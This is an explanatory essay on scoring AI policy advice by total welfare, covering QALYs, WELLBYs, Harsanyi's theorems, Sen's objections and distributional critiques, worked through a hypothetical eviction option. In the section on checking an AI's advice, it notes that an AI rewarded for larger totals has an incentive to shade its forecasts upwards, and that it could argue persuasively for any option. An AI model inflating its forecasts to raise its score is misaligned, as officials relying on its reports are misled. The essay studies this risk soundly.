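# What total welfare leaves out when it is used to score AI policy advice

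## How is policy advice scored by total welfare?

Governments choose between policies partly by estimating how much good each one would do. Officials list the people a policy affects, estimate how much each person gains or loses, convert the gains and losses into a common unit and add them up. The total is a single number for each policy, so officials can compare policies as different as a bus route and a mental health clinic.

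The units vary. Health bodies count quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), wellbeing researchers count points of life satisfaction (WELLBYs), and finance ministries track gross domestic product (GDP). QALYs and WELLBYs are meant to measure welfare, or how well people's lives go for them. Adding up either one across everyone a policy affects gives a welfare total. GDP measures production and is at most a rough proxy for welfare.

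Evaluators can use a number that ranks policies to grade advice about policies too. An adviser who recommends the policy with the largest total gets full marks, and one who recommends a lower-ranked policy gets fewer. A human adviser brings her own scruples to the job however she is graded, but grades can shape an AI adviser. Developers train language models by rewarding some outputs over others, so the formula they use as the reward, called the scoring rule, largely determines what the model recommends. If that formula is a welfare total, the training also leaves out whatever the total omits.

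### QALYs, WELLBYs and GDP

A QALY is one year of life multiplied by a health weight, where 1 stands for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY. The weights come from questionnaires. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, recommends one called EQ-5D-5L. Patients rate themselves on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each on five levels from no problem to extreme problem. A formula based on how the public values different states of health then turns the five answers into one weight. States valued as worse than being dead get weights below zero.

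In a 2026 briefing, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of Helen, an invented patient with a long-term illness and a health weight of 0.61. Untreated, she would live three more years, which equals 1.83 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A new treatment would raise her weight to 0.97 and give her five years, or 4.85 QALYs, a gain of 3.02. About 1.08 of that gain comes from feeling better during the three years she would have had anyway, and 1.94 comes from the two extra years. The main attraction of the measure is that it puts living longer and living better on one scale.

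A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. Since 2011, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked people across the UK, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with 0 for "not at all" and 10 for "completely". A scheme that raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for three years produces 300 WELLBYs (0.5 × 200 × 3). To estimate a policy's effect, analysts compare the answers of people it reached with those of similar people it did not reach, ideally in a randomised trial, rather than asking people how much the policy improved their lives.

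The UK Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values one WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a low value of £10,000 and a high one of £16,000. If a trial finds that a policy lifts participants by 0.2 points, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per person for each year it lasts. The £13,000 figure is still official. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document and announced no new one, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Analysts who want current prices have to adjust for inflation themselves. The consultancy State of Life arrived at £15,300 in *Social impact made simpler* (2024).

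HM Treasury states two assumptions behind the price. The first is that steps on the scale are equal, so going from 3 to 4 does a person as much good as going from 7 to 8. The second is that a one-point change means the same for everybody. Without these assumptions, adding one person's points to another's would make little sense. The Treasury also values a lost point the same as a gained one.

GDP is the market value of what a country or region produces in a period. A region of 1,000 people that produces goods and services worth £36 million in a year has a GDP of £36 million, or £36,000 per head. Neither figure shows who receives the income or how people feel about their lives. In the UK, GDP per head and average life satisfaction moved broadly together until the pandemic. Since then, GDP per head has recovered while life satisfaction has stayed below its earlier peak, as the ONS reported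 in *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). British policy over those years would therefore have scored better on GDP per head than on life satisfaction.

### Who uses them, and how far they trust them

NICE, the best-known user of QALYs, divides the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it brings and compares the result with a threshold. If Helen's treatment cost £60,000 more than her existing care, it would cost a little under £20,000 per QALY, which would pass. The threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, when the government raised it to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a pharmaceuticals arrangement with the United States. NICE expects the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines a year. Other countries commonly use QALYs too, but more loosely. POST cites a 2026 review of 19 high-income countries in which 15 used QALYs in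 decisions and only England, Ireland and the Netherlands had an explicit threshold.

HM Treasury's manual for appraising policies, *The Green Book* (2026), applies more widely. UK departments and public bodies must follow it whenever they propose significant public spending. Officials express costs and benefits in pounds where they can, including health, life satisfaction and economic output, and subtract the costs from the benefits. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 for this purpose, about double the top of NICE's range. POST explains that the Treasury's figure is an estimate of what a year of healthy life is worth to society, while NICE has a fixed health budget and must consider what else the same money could buy.

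WELLBYs are newer in government, and officials use them less consistently. A 2022 strategy document on regional inequality valued the gain from lifting the bottom quarter of places to average life satisfaction at between £57 billion and £92 billion. The OECD gives this example in *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom*, alongside work on the value of culture and heritage. But the World Wellbeing Movement, a charity that campaigns for the measure, complained in *Wellbeing and the Budget* in October 2026 that departments' use of the Treasury's guidance is limited and inconsistent.

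In *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing*, Dayson, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied an English programme that referred people with mental ill-health to outdoor and nature-based activities. They estimated a social return of between £2.38 and £5.90 for each pound spent. WELLBYs worked well for cheaper schemes and milder needs, but less well for costly support to people with severe illness, for which the researchers thought clinical measures might be better.

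Charity evaluators go further than most governments in ranking options by total welfare. In *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY?*, McGuire, Dupret and Plant reported 71.3 WELLBYs per $1,000 for StrongMinds, which provides group psychotherapy, and 7.5 for GiveDirectly, which gives people cash. A donor who looked only at income gained would probably have ranked GiveDirectly first.

None of the public bodies decides by a plain sum alone. NICE multiplies QALY gains by 1.2 or 1.7 for the more severe illnesses. HM Treasury tells officials to rank options by their monetary totals first and then to consider what the totals miss: benefits nobody can price, risks, the cost to public funds, and how gains and losses fall on different groups. It also tells them not to reject a proposal merely because its benefits fall below some fixed multiple of its costs. Officials can follow such instructions, but training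 an AI normally requires reducing the judgement to one number before training starts, and a total is the obvious choice.

### Where AI comes in

Total welfare can be applied to an AI system in two roles, one of which is adviser. In that role, a language model reads a policy problem and recommends an option. Somebody then forecasts how the option would affect each person's welfare, adds up the forecasts and records the sum as the grade. If the grade is only a test result, a buyer can use it to choose between models. If developers use it in training, they repeat the exercise many thousands of times and adjust the model after each round to make high-scoring recommendations more likely. Either way, an official still reads the advice and can reject it.

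When the system is an allocator, it hands out hospital beds, housing places or grants itself. The scoring rule affects people directly, unless someone has built in a check. Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they control the budget.

Not all research on AI in policy analysis uses welfare measures. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) at Cardiff University had three language models draft recommendations for public services from the findings of 110 reports on British care homes, American foster care and serious child-protection cases. They paired each report's findings with the recommendations that human reviewers had drawn from them, 493 in all, and measured how closely the models' drafts matched. Experts with experience of government policymaking also rated 240 of the drafts from 1 to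 3 on qualities such as coherence and relevance to the evidence.

A model does well on the Cardiff test by writing what a competent reviewer would have written, so it also picks up the reviewer's habits, scruples and any blind spots. Scoring by total welfare instead rewards the model for finding the option with the largest sum, whether or not any reviewer would have suggested it.

The second approach has backers. The University of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, in its *Annual Report 26* (2026), lists among its research questions how best to write algorithms that optimise wellbeing. The centre presents this as an aim and does not describe a working policy adviser. Google DeepMind has also taken up automated policy evaluation.

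Governments already struggle to measure the results of their policies, and anyone who builds such an adviser will have the same difficulty. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) argues for using AI in government, and opens with a failure that did not involve AI. In 2014 the UK Ministry of Justice hired private companies to supervise many offenders and paid them partly by results. Reoffending figures took two years to arrive, and nobody could trace them to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22% more offences each, which more than offset the improvement. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

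Life satisfaction has the same drawback as reoffending, probably in a worse form. A policy's effect takes years to show up in surveys, and many other things affect the answers in the meantime. Developers who want to train an adviser this year therefore have to reward it with forecast WELLBYs, and its advice can be no better than those forecasts. But the most important objections to totals would remain even if every forecast were perfect, as a small invented case illustrates.

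### Four policies for one region

In a hypothetical region of 1,000 people, 900 report a life satisfaction of 8 and 100 report 3, so the average is 7.50. *The 2026 UK Wellbeing Report* (World Wellbeing Movement, 2026) gives a similar UK average of 7.51 for 2025. An adviser must recommend one of four policies. All effects last exactly one year, and everyone knows them with certainty.

Option A gives each of the 900 an extra half point. Option B raises each of the 100 from 3 to 7. Option C evicts ten of the 900 from their homes without their consent, which drops them from 8 to 3. It then uses the land for something that raises the other 890 by one point each. Option D adds 140 people to the region who would otherwise not exist, each with a life satisfaction of 5.

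| Option | Calculation | Change in WELLBYs | New total | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 × 0.5 | +450 | 7,950 | 7.95 |
| B | 100 × 4 | +400 | 7,900 | 7.90 |
| C | (890 × 1) − (10 × 5) | +840 | 8,340 | 8.34 |
| D | 140 × 5 | +700 | 8,200 | 7.19 |

Ranked by total welfare, the options run C, D, A, B. At £13,000 per WELLBY, option C is worth £10.92 million and option B £5.2 million, so an adviser graded on the total loses more than half the available marks for recommending B, which helps the people at 3. According to the World Wellbeing Movement's figures, becoming widowed or unemployed is associated with an average drop of 0.7 points. Under option C, ten people each lose about seven times that, but the gains of 50 of their neighbours cancel their combined loss of 50 WELLBYs.

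Option D needs an extra step because the Treasury defines a WELLBY as a change in somebody's satisfaction, and the 140 new people have no earlier level to change from. McGuire and colleagues show how to extend the unit by counting another year of life for a man at 7 as 7 WELLBYs. Applying the same method to the new people gives 5 WELLBYs for each of them. This assumes that the neutral point, where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, is 0, but its true level is unknown.

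### The claims inside a total

Many people will want to object to at least one of these rankings, and it helps to know which part of the method they object to. Ranking policies by total welfare is utilitarianism applied to government, and the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen divided utilitarianism into three claims that a person can accept or reject separately.

- Consequentialism: choices are judged only by the states of affairs they bring about.
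- Welfarism: states of affairs are judged only by how well off each person is in them.
- Sum-ranking: one set of individual welfare levels is at least as good as another exactly when its sum is at least as large.

Worries about distribution concern sum-ranking. Someone who thinks the region should choose B over A can agree that only outcomes matter, and that only welfare matters in an outcome, but still reject adding up people's welfare to rank outcomes. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, points out that under the utilitarian rule even the smallest gain in the sum outweighs the most blatant inequality. He also notes that other welfarist rules are available. One judges a state by its worst-off person. Using the same survey data, that rule puts B first by a wide margin, because the worst-off are at 7 under B, while the worst-off person is still at 3 under A, C and D.

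Option C has a different problem. Part of it is distributive, since ten people bear all the loss. But if the region compensated the ten so generously that they ended the year at 8.1, option C would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. No rule for combining welfare levels that gives weight to every gain could then count against it, yet the officials would still have forced ten people out of their homes without asking them. Anyone who objects to that has to reject one of the other two claims.

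She might reject consequentialism and hold that the government may not do this to people, however good the result. Or she might keep consequentialism but reject welfarism, and hold that a forced eviction makes the outcome worse in itself, apart from its effect on life satisfaction. Welfarism rules this out. If ten people in one region are at 3 because officials evicted them, ten in another are at 3 because of a flood, and everyone else is at matching levels, a welfarist must call the two states equally good. Someone who rejects welfarism could in principle add a penalty for evictions to the score, whereas someone who rejects consequentialism will want evictions excluded from the options before anyone calculates a score.

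Choosing total over average welfare can change the ranking only when the options differ in population size. If the same 1,000 people exist under every option, the average is the total divided by 1,000, so both give the same order. Option D, which adds residents, raises the total by 700 but lowers the average from 7.50 to 7.19, even though none of the original residents is worse off. By average, the order is C, A, B, D, and D ranks below doing nothing.

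## Why score advice by a single total?

Ranking by total welfare puts option C first even though C involves evictions, and many people will count that against the method. But there are strong arguments for the method, and anyone who rejects the ranking should be able to say where those arguments go wrong.

### The case for one objective

A policymaker with several goals often finds that one policy does better on health and another on income. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *The Case for Wellbeing*, argue that she can choose coherently only if she has a single objective that ranks every option, a "common currency". Combining the goals into an index does not solve the problem, because somebody still needs a reason for choosing the weights. They propose how people feel about their lives as the objective. In their view, health, income, freedom and peace are good because of what they do for people's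 experience, and nobody can name a further thing that makes experience matter.

Governments can waste money when departments don't measure benefits in a common unit. In an invented example, a health department funds projects that cost up to £20,000 per healthy life-year, and a transport department funds safety schemes that cost up to £80,000. The last £8 million of transport spending therefore buys 100 life-years, while the health department has turned down projects that would have bought about 400 for the same money. Moving the £8 million gains about 300 life-years at no extra cost, and further transfers add more until the last pound buys the same amount in both departments. Each department can defend its own decisions, and the waste shows up only when someone measures the benefits of both budgets in the same unit.

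The example supports a consistent exchange rate between money and life-years. It does not show that every life-year should count equally, since a government could apply NICE's multipliers for severe illness in both departments and waste nothing. Coherence does not strictly require trade-offs either. A government could consistently choose the policy with the fewest deaths and consider income only to break ties, although it would then spend any sum to prevent one death. Layard and De Neve's argument works best against unstated weights and weights that change from one decision to the next.

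### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Even with one objective, adding up individual scores needs a justification. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill said very little about this. The economist John Harsanyi offered two arguments, in 1953 and 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider these arguments a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory.

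Both arguments rely on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by the average utility of their possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The numbers come from comparing gambles. Suppose Ann's best possible outcome has utility 1 and her worst has 0. If she finds a steady job exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the job has utility 0.7. For this method to work, Ann must be able to compare any two gambles. If she ranks A above B and B above C, she must rank A above C, and her rankings must not shift abruptly as probabilities change. They must also satisfy the independence axiom: if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

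The 1953 argument imagines an observer who must choose a policy and then live as one of the people it affects, with an equal chance of being each of them. In the invented region, she faces these prospects:

| Option | Her chances | Expected life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% at 8.5, 10% at 3 | 7.95 |
| B | 90% at 8, 10% at 7 | 7.90 |
| C | 89% at 9, 11% at 3 | 8.34 |

Her 11% chance of ending up at 3 under option C includes a 1% chance of eviction. If her utility rises linearly with life satisfaction, she still picks C.

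Harsanyi assumes that the observer obeys expected utility theory, that she takes on the tastes of whichever person she imagines being, and that the morally better option is the one she would prefer. These premises imply that options rank by the average of everyone's utility, as she judges it. For a fixed population, the sum gives the same order. The argument does not cover Option D, because it requires a fixed list of people the observer might turn out to be.

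The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but did not let the observer use probabilities. She looks only at the worst position under each option, so she chooses B. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think he had poor reasons for withholding the probabilities. Rawls's rule also has a serious drawback, because she would have to refuse any gain for the other 999 people, however large, if it meant a slight loss for the worst-off person.

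### The 1955 theorem

Harsanyi's second argument needs no imaginary observer. It has three premises:

- For each individual, the ranking of prospects from better to worse satisfies expected utility theory.
- Society's ranking of prospects satisfies it too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for society.

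The conclusion is that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people, Ann and Bob, shows why the utilities are added. Each person's utility runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Social utility is 0 when both have their worst outcome and 1 when both have their best. Let *w* be the social utility when Ann has her best outcome and Bob his worst, and *v* the social utility in the reverse case.

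1. Ann gets an outcome with utility *a*, and Bob gets his worst. For Ann, this is exactly as good as a chance *a* of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Bob gets his worst either way. By the third premise society is indifferent as well, so the social utility is *a* × *w*.
2. By the same reasoning, if Bob gets an outcome with utility *s* and Ann gets her worst, the social utility is *s* × *v*.
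3. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob *s*, and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann *a* and Bob his worst, while tails gives Bob *s* and Ann her worst. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so society must be indifferent between them.
4. If *x* is the social utility of Ann getting *a* and Bob getting *s* together, the first toss is worth *x*/2 and the second (*aw* + *sv*)/2. Therefore *x* = *aw* + *sv*.

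Someone who values equality for its own sake will object at step 3. In the first toss, Ann and Bob either both do well or both do badly, while in the second, one always does well and the other badly. Under the third premise, society must give this difference no weight.

The proof does not require *w* and *v* to be equal. Ann's weight could be 0.9 and Bob's 0.1, and all three premises would still hold. The weights also depend on arbitrary units. Doubling every number on Ann's scale and halving her weight leaves the ranking of outcomes the same. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing unless we can compare Ann's welfare with Bob's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk assume that such comparisons are possible and add a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Everyone's utility is then measured on one scale and given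 the same weight.

*Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (Ng, 1990) makes the same repair with an axiom of anonymity. It also cites an earlier theorem of Ng's that derives the unweighted sum differently. The theorem assumes that people cannot notice very small differences, and that society prefers one option to another if at least half the population prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The axiom and the theorem are both meant to supply equal weights, which HM Treasury simply assumes when it counts a one-point change the same for everybody.

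The theorem also appears in debates about what goals to give an AI. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues against adding a separate term for equality to an AI's utility function, because the theorem's axioms deserve more trust than the intuition behind it. That advice is sound only if the utilities in the sum measure what people want to see shared fairly.

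### Do the utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure what utilitarians want to add up, which is how well people's lives go. The utilities describe how someone ranks gambles. Suppose the observer is cautious, and her utility for a life is the square root of its life satisfaction. Her average utility is 2.80 under A, 2.81 under B and 2.86 under C. She ranks B above A, although A has the larger total of life satisfaction. Harsanyi's premises all hold, but she gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off, so she is not ranking by total welfare.

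The economist John Weymark also argued that summing utilities is partly a matter of notation. Squaring the utilities, for example, relabels them without changing anyone's preferences. The social formula is then no longer a plain sum, though it ranks everything as before.

Greaves replies that there was no separate fact for Harsanyi to miss, because before decision theory, words like "well-being" ranked lives as better or worse without settling how large the differences were. She considers gambles a legitimate way to settle this, and calls the whole dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". If she is right, the cautious observer's square roots are the amounts of welfare. Harsanyi can then call his result utilitarian, but the total has to add up those square roots rather than life-satisfaction points.

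Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen with a proof. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare and has no view about risk. They then show that if she can extend her ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, her welfare numbers must match the gamble-based utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Anyone else who meets the conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

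Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about extending the ranking. If Ann would sensibly take 5 units of welfare for certain over a coin toss between 0 and 10, no such extension exists. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that any utilitarian theorist would reject the assumption. They may be right, but people who are not yet utilitarians have no reason to grant it. So Sen's objection to the claim that Harsanyi proved utilitarianism outright still stands. The theorem does connect two questions that people tend to treat separately. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that anyone who accepts its premises and thinks it right to be cautious with one's own welfare must also give priority to the worse off.

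### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against the premise that society should obey expected utility theory. Suppose a council has one flat and two equally needy applicants, Ann and Bob, and giving it to either would be equally good. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is as good as giving the flat to Ann, because both results of the toss have the same value. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a chance. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the example and finds that even very weak requirements of fair chances conflict with the theory's independence axiom.

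Defenders of the theorem have two main replies. One is that "Ann gets the flat after a fair draw" and "Ann gets the flat because an official picked her" are different outcomes, so society can rank the first higher without breaking any axiom. The other is that a council that followed Diamond's preference could never act on the result of a toss. Once the coin has landed for Ann, the council is again about to give her the flat outright, so by the same reasoning it should toss again.

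The second reply is weak if having had a fair chance still matters after the coin lands. The first reply works, but it changes what the score has to measure. A fair draw raises total life satisfaction only if the draw makes somebody more satisfied. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi against Sen, but they call Diamond's objection weighty and do not rebut it.

### Why only welfare should count

Harsanyi's theorem concerns how to combine people's utilities. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) separately derives welfarism from three conditions. Unlimited domain requires the ranking method to work for every possible combination of welfare levels and other facts. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two options to depend only on facts about those two, and is unrelated to the independence axiom for gambles. Pareto indifference treats two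 options as equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both.

Adding a third state to the earlier comparison of evictions and a flood shows how these conditions shut out everything else. Suppose an evaluator has to rank three states of a region:

- In the first, everyone is at 8.
- In the second, ten people are at 3 because officials evicted them, and everyone else is at 9.
- In the third, everybody has the same level as in the second, but a flood caused the losses.

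She thinks the gains to the majority justify the flood losses but not the evictions, so she ranks the flood state above the first state and the first state above the eviction state. But by Pareto indifference the flood and eviction states are equally good, so her ranking is inconsistent. Unlimited domain requires her method to cover this case, and independence rules out the reply that each ranking holds only when the third state is absent.

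To keep her view, she has to give up one of the conditions. Pareto indifference is the obvious candidate, although dropping it means sometimes ranking one option above another even though it is better for nobody. Even if she keeps all three conditions, the theorem doesn't require her to add up people's welfare, because ranking options only by the welfare of the worst-off person also meets them.

### From welfare to survey points

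These results are about welfare itself. An official who scores advice has questionnaire answers, health weights or national accounts, and needs further evidence that these measure welfare.

In *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, a later version of their theorem, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004) write that the axioms lose much of their appeal unless the account of well-being covers every aspect of a good life, including autonomy, liberty and good relationships. This matters for the compensated version of option C, in which the ten evicted people end the year at 8.1. According to the survey, 900 people have gained and nobody has lost. On an account that includes autonomy, the ten may still be worse off, so a welfarist can object to the policy even though a score based on the survey shows no harm.

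WELLBYs also require equal steps on the life-satisfaction scale. When people answer the life-satisfaction question twice, their answers shift by about the same amount at every point on the scale, and Layard and De Neve infer from this that the step from 3 to 4 is as noticeable as the step from 8 to 9. But equally noticeable steps may not be equally valuable. Harsanyi's sum has a further requirement, that people treat a guaranteed 5 as being as good as an even chance of 0 or 10, and the survey has no questions about gambles. Individual answers are also noisy. In one study, answers given two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

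QALYs have a related problem. Health economists sometimes set the weights with the time trade-off, which gives a state a weight of 0.5 if two years in it are as good as one year in full health. This assumes that a person's welfare simply adds up over time. In another method, the person trade-off, respondents say how many people in one state would balance a given number in another. This assumes, without argument, that welfare adds up across people. People's preferences can also differ from what is good for them because, as Ng points out, they may be ignorant, act irrationally, or care about others. If a score counts a voter's concern for her neighbours as part of her own welfare and then adds the neighbours' welfare too, it counts the neighbours twice.

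These arguments give almost no support for using GDP as the total. As Layard and De Neve point out, GDP counts a pound the same whether it goes to a rich person or a poor one, so it can rise while many poor people become worse off. The traditional defence is that the winners could compensate the losers, but unless they actually do, the losers are still worse off.

### Checking an AI's advice

Another argument for a total is that it makes an AI's advice easier to check. An official who receives a long, fluent recommendation may find it hard to tell whether the reasoning is good. If the AI were told to balance growth, fairness and liberty, a capable model could make a persuasive case for any of the four options by stressing a different goal each time. A total leaves less room for this, because the AI has to state how many people each option affects, by how much and for how long, and anyone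 can redo the sum.

Suppose the AI recommends option B over option A, although B's forecast total is 50 WELLBYs lower. B comes out ahead only if it raises each of the 100 people by more than 4.5 points instead of the forecast 4. The disagreement is then about one number, which officials can test with a survey a year later. They can also give the same problems to two rival models and compare the totals of the options they pick.

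Layard and De Neve make a similar case for life satisfaction. It is measured by a single question that policymakers could answer themselves. No analyst has to choose weights for a list of indicators, because each citizen in effect applies her own when she says how satisfied she is. The public can therefore understand the score without trusting an expert's index.

However, recomputing a total checks only the arithmetic, not the forecasts behind it. Giving an AI higher marks for larger totals also creates an incentive to shade its forecasts upwards, so someone independent has to supply or test them. Totals are easy to recompute because the formula is fixed and published. A formula that counted gains to the worst-off people double would be just as easy to recompute, and it would give option B a score of 800 and option A a score of 450.

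## What does adding up ignore about who gains and who loses?

Option A scores 450 WELLBYs and option B scores 400, although A does nothing for the 100 people at 3 and B brings them to within a point of everyone else. The totals don't show who gains. Option A's new total of 7,950 would be the same if all 1,000 residents were at 7.95, or if 795 were at 10 and 205 at 0, so sum-ranking treats all three distributions as equally good.

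Critics argue that adding up welfare is unfair to people who are already badly off, to people who lose a great deal so that many others can gain a little, and to disabled people, whose added years of life count as fewer quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Utilitarians have replies to all these objections, and some of these replies are good.

### Does the sum favour equality anyway?

Utilitarians usually reply to concerns about inequality that their rule already favours the poor, because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Suppose each doubling of income adds half a point of life satisfaction. Moving £10,000 from someone on £90,000 to someone on £10,000 then lowers the first person's life satisfaction by about 0.08 points and raises the second's by 0.5. The total rises, so an adviser graded on WELLBYs would recommend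 the transfer.

The reply works for money but doesn't support option B. Analysts account for money's declining usefulness when they convert pounds into points, and the effects of A and B are already in points. HM Treasury treats those points as equal steps, so anyone who marked down the gains of the people at 8 because of diminishing utility would be applying the same discount twice. A supporter of B could argue that the scale is wrong, and that climbing from 3 to 7 is worth more than four ordinary points. Evidence could count for or against that claim, because it is about measurement. If she accepts the measurements and still wants B, she has to give up sum-ranking and say that a given amount of welfare matters more when it goes to someone who has less.

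Even with money, the tendency towards equality depends on people being alike. Sen considers a utilitarian who divides a fixed cake by adjusting the slices until one more crumb would add the same utility for everybody. If everyone gets the same utility from the same amount of cake, the slices and everyone's welfare end up equal, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". He then imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility as somebody else from any given income.

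In an invented example, Bob and Ann have £100,000 to share. Bob's utility is the square root of his income in thousands of pounds. Ann is disabled and gets half as much utility as Bob would from the same income.

| Division | Ann's income | Bob's income | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | £20,000 | £80,000 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Equal incomes | £50,000 | £50,000 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
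| Equal utility | £80,000 | £20,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

Ann gets less welfare out of each pound, so the utilitarian division, which maximizes total welfare, also gives her fewer pounds. In this example, that division is the exact reverse of the one that would make the two people equally well off.

Sen's objection applies only to people who are worse off overall and also gain less from the next pound. Many disabled people gain more than others from extra income, so the sum favours them. Sen also takes utility to describe how well people are doing. Someone could instead define the units so that a unit for Ann always matters exactly as much as a unit for Bob. The total would then never be wrong, but only because whoever defined the units had already made the moral judgement.

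Harsanyi answered that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between equally urgent needs. If officials give Ann a pound that would have done more for Bob, they have put her smaller benefit ahead of his larger one. That describes the choice accurately, but Harsanyi's argument assumes that the urgency of a need is simply the size of the benefit from meeting it. Sen denies this, and he can do so without claiming that Ann's disadvantage should always decide who gets the pound. Any rule that gives some weight to how badly off she already is does more than add up benefits.

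Policy advisers will meet people in Ann's position fairly often, because severe problems tend to be expensive to treat. An adviser graded on WELLBYs per pound would learn to steer money towards people who are cheaper to help.

### A test for everyone, or a better test for half

Many people will accept a smaller total benefit to avoid leaving some of the population out. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts in medical decision making how a government should spend a fixed budget on screening people at low risk of colon cancer. The government could give a cheap test to all of them and prevent 1,000 deaths, or give a more accurate test to half of them and prevent 1,100.

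Among the jurors, 56% chose the cheap test for everyone, as did 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the experts. Most who chose it cited equity. A smaller number thought that testing only half the population was politically impossible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify it. The experts' answers are the most surprising, since people in their field often do the cost-effectiveness studies that recommend the other test.

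Later surveys found the same split, though the proportions varied considerably. Li, Wong and colleagues, in *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, gave the scenario to 881 medical students and doctors in the Boston area. Among the students, 36% chose the test for everyone, compared with 44% of the doctors in training and 53% of the practising physicians. They also cite a Swiss survey in which only 26% of physicians favoured the more cost-effective test. Fewer than half of the people Li and colleagues contacted replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

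It is harder to say what these respondents value. Giving everyone the cheap test equalises access to a test, but it does not make health more equal in any obvious way, since 100 more people die of cancer. In a low-risk population of one million, it gives each person a 1,000 in a million chance of being saved. If officials instead chose by lottery which half got the better test, each person's chance before the draw would be 1,100 in a million. Choosing the cheap test over that lottery means rejecting Harsanyi's premise that a prospect which is better for everyone is better for society.

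But the scenario did not mention a lottery. Some people in Li and colleagues' survey worried about how anyone could choose the half fairly. If officials chose by postcode, people outside the chosen areas would have no chance, and Harsanyi's premise would not apply.

The preference also depends on how researchers describe the choice. In *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001) varied the share of the population that each test could reach. Support for the wider test was stronger when it covered everybody than when it covered only half the population. Someone who simply wants benefits spread widely should prefer the wider test in both cases. Respondents seem to care especially about leaving nobody out, and a utilitarian can fairly ask whether that is worth 100 lives. The surveys are better evidence about what the public will accept than about which test is right.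 An adviser trained to pick the test that saves 1,100 lives would still need to warn officials that about half the public may object.

### One person's loss and many people's gains

Option C lowers ten people from 8 to 3 and raises 890 others by one point each. This would be an ordinary trade-off if all the gains and losses fell within one life. People accept an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and nobody thinks they are wronging their present selves. Utilitarians make the same calculation across different people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls objected that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." Philosophers call this distinction the separateness of persons.

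One version of the objection is that the losers aren't compensated. The dentist's patient benefits from her own suffering, but the ten evicted residents get nothing from their neighbours' extra point. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply on the utilitarian's behalf that the neighbours are separate persons too, each with only one life. Almost everyone also accepts some uncompensated losses. Anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need agrees that a government may sometimes make one person worse off to benefit another.

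The tax example shows that a loss can be justified without compensation, but not that adding up gains and losses is the right way to decide when. A tax on high earners typically takes something they will hardly miss and gives others something they badly need, whereas option C does the reverse. People can therefore consistently support the tax and oppose the evictions.

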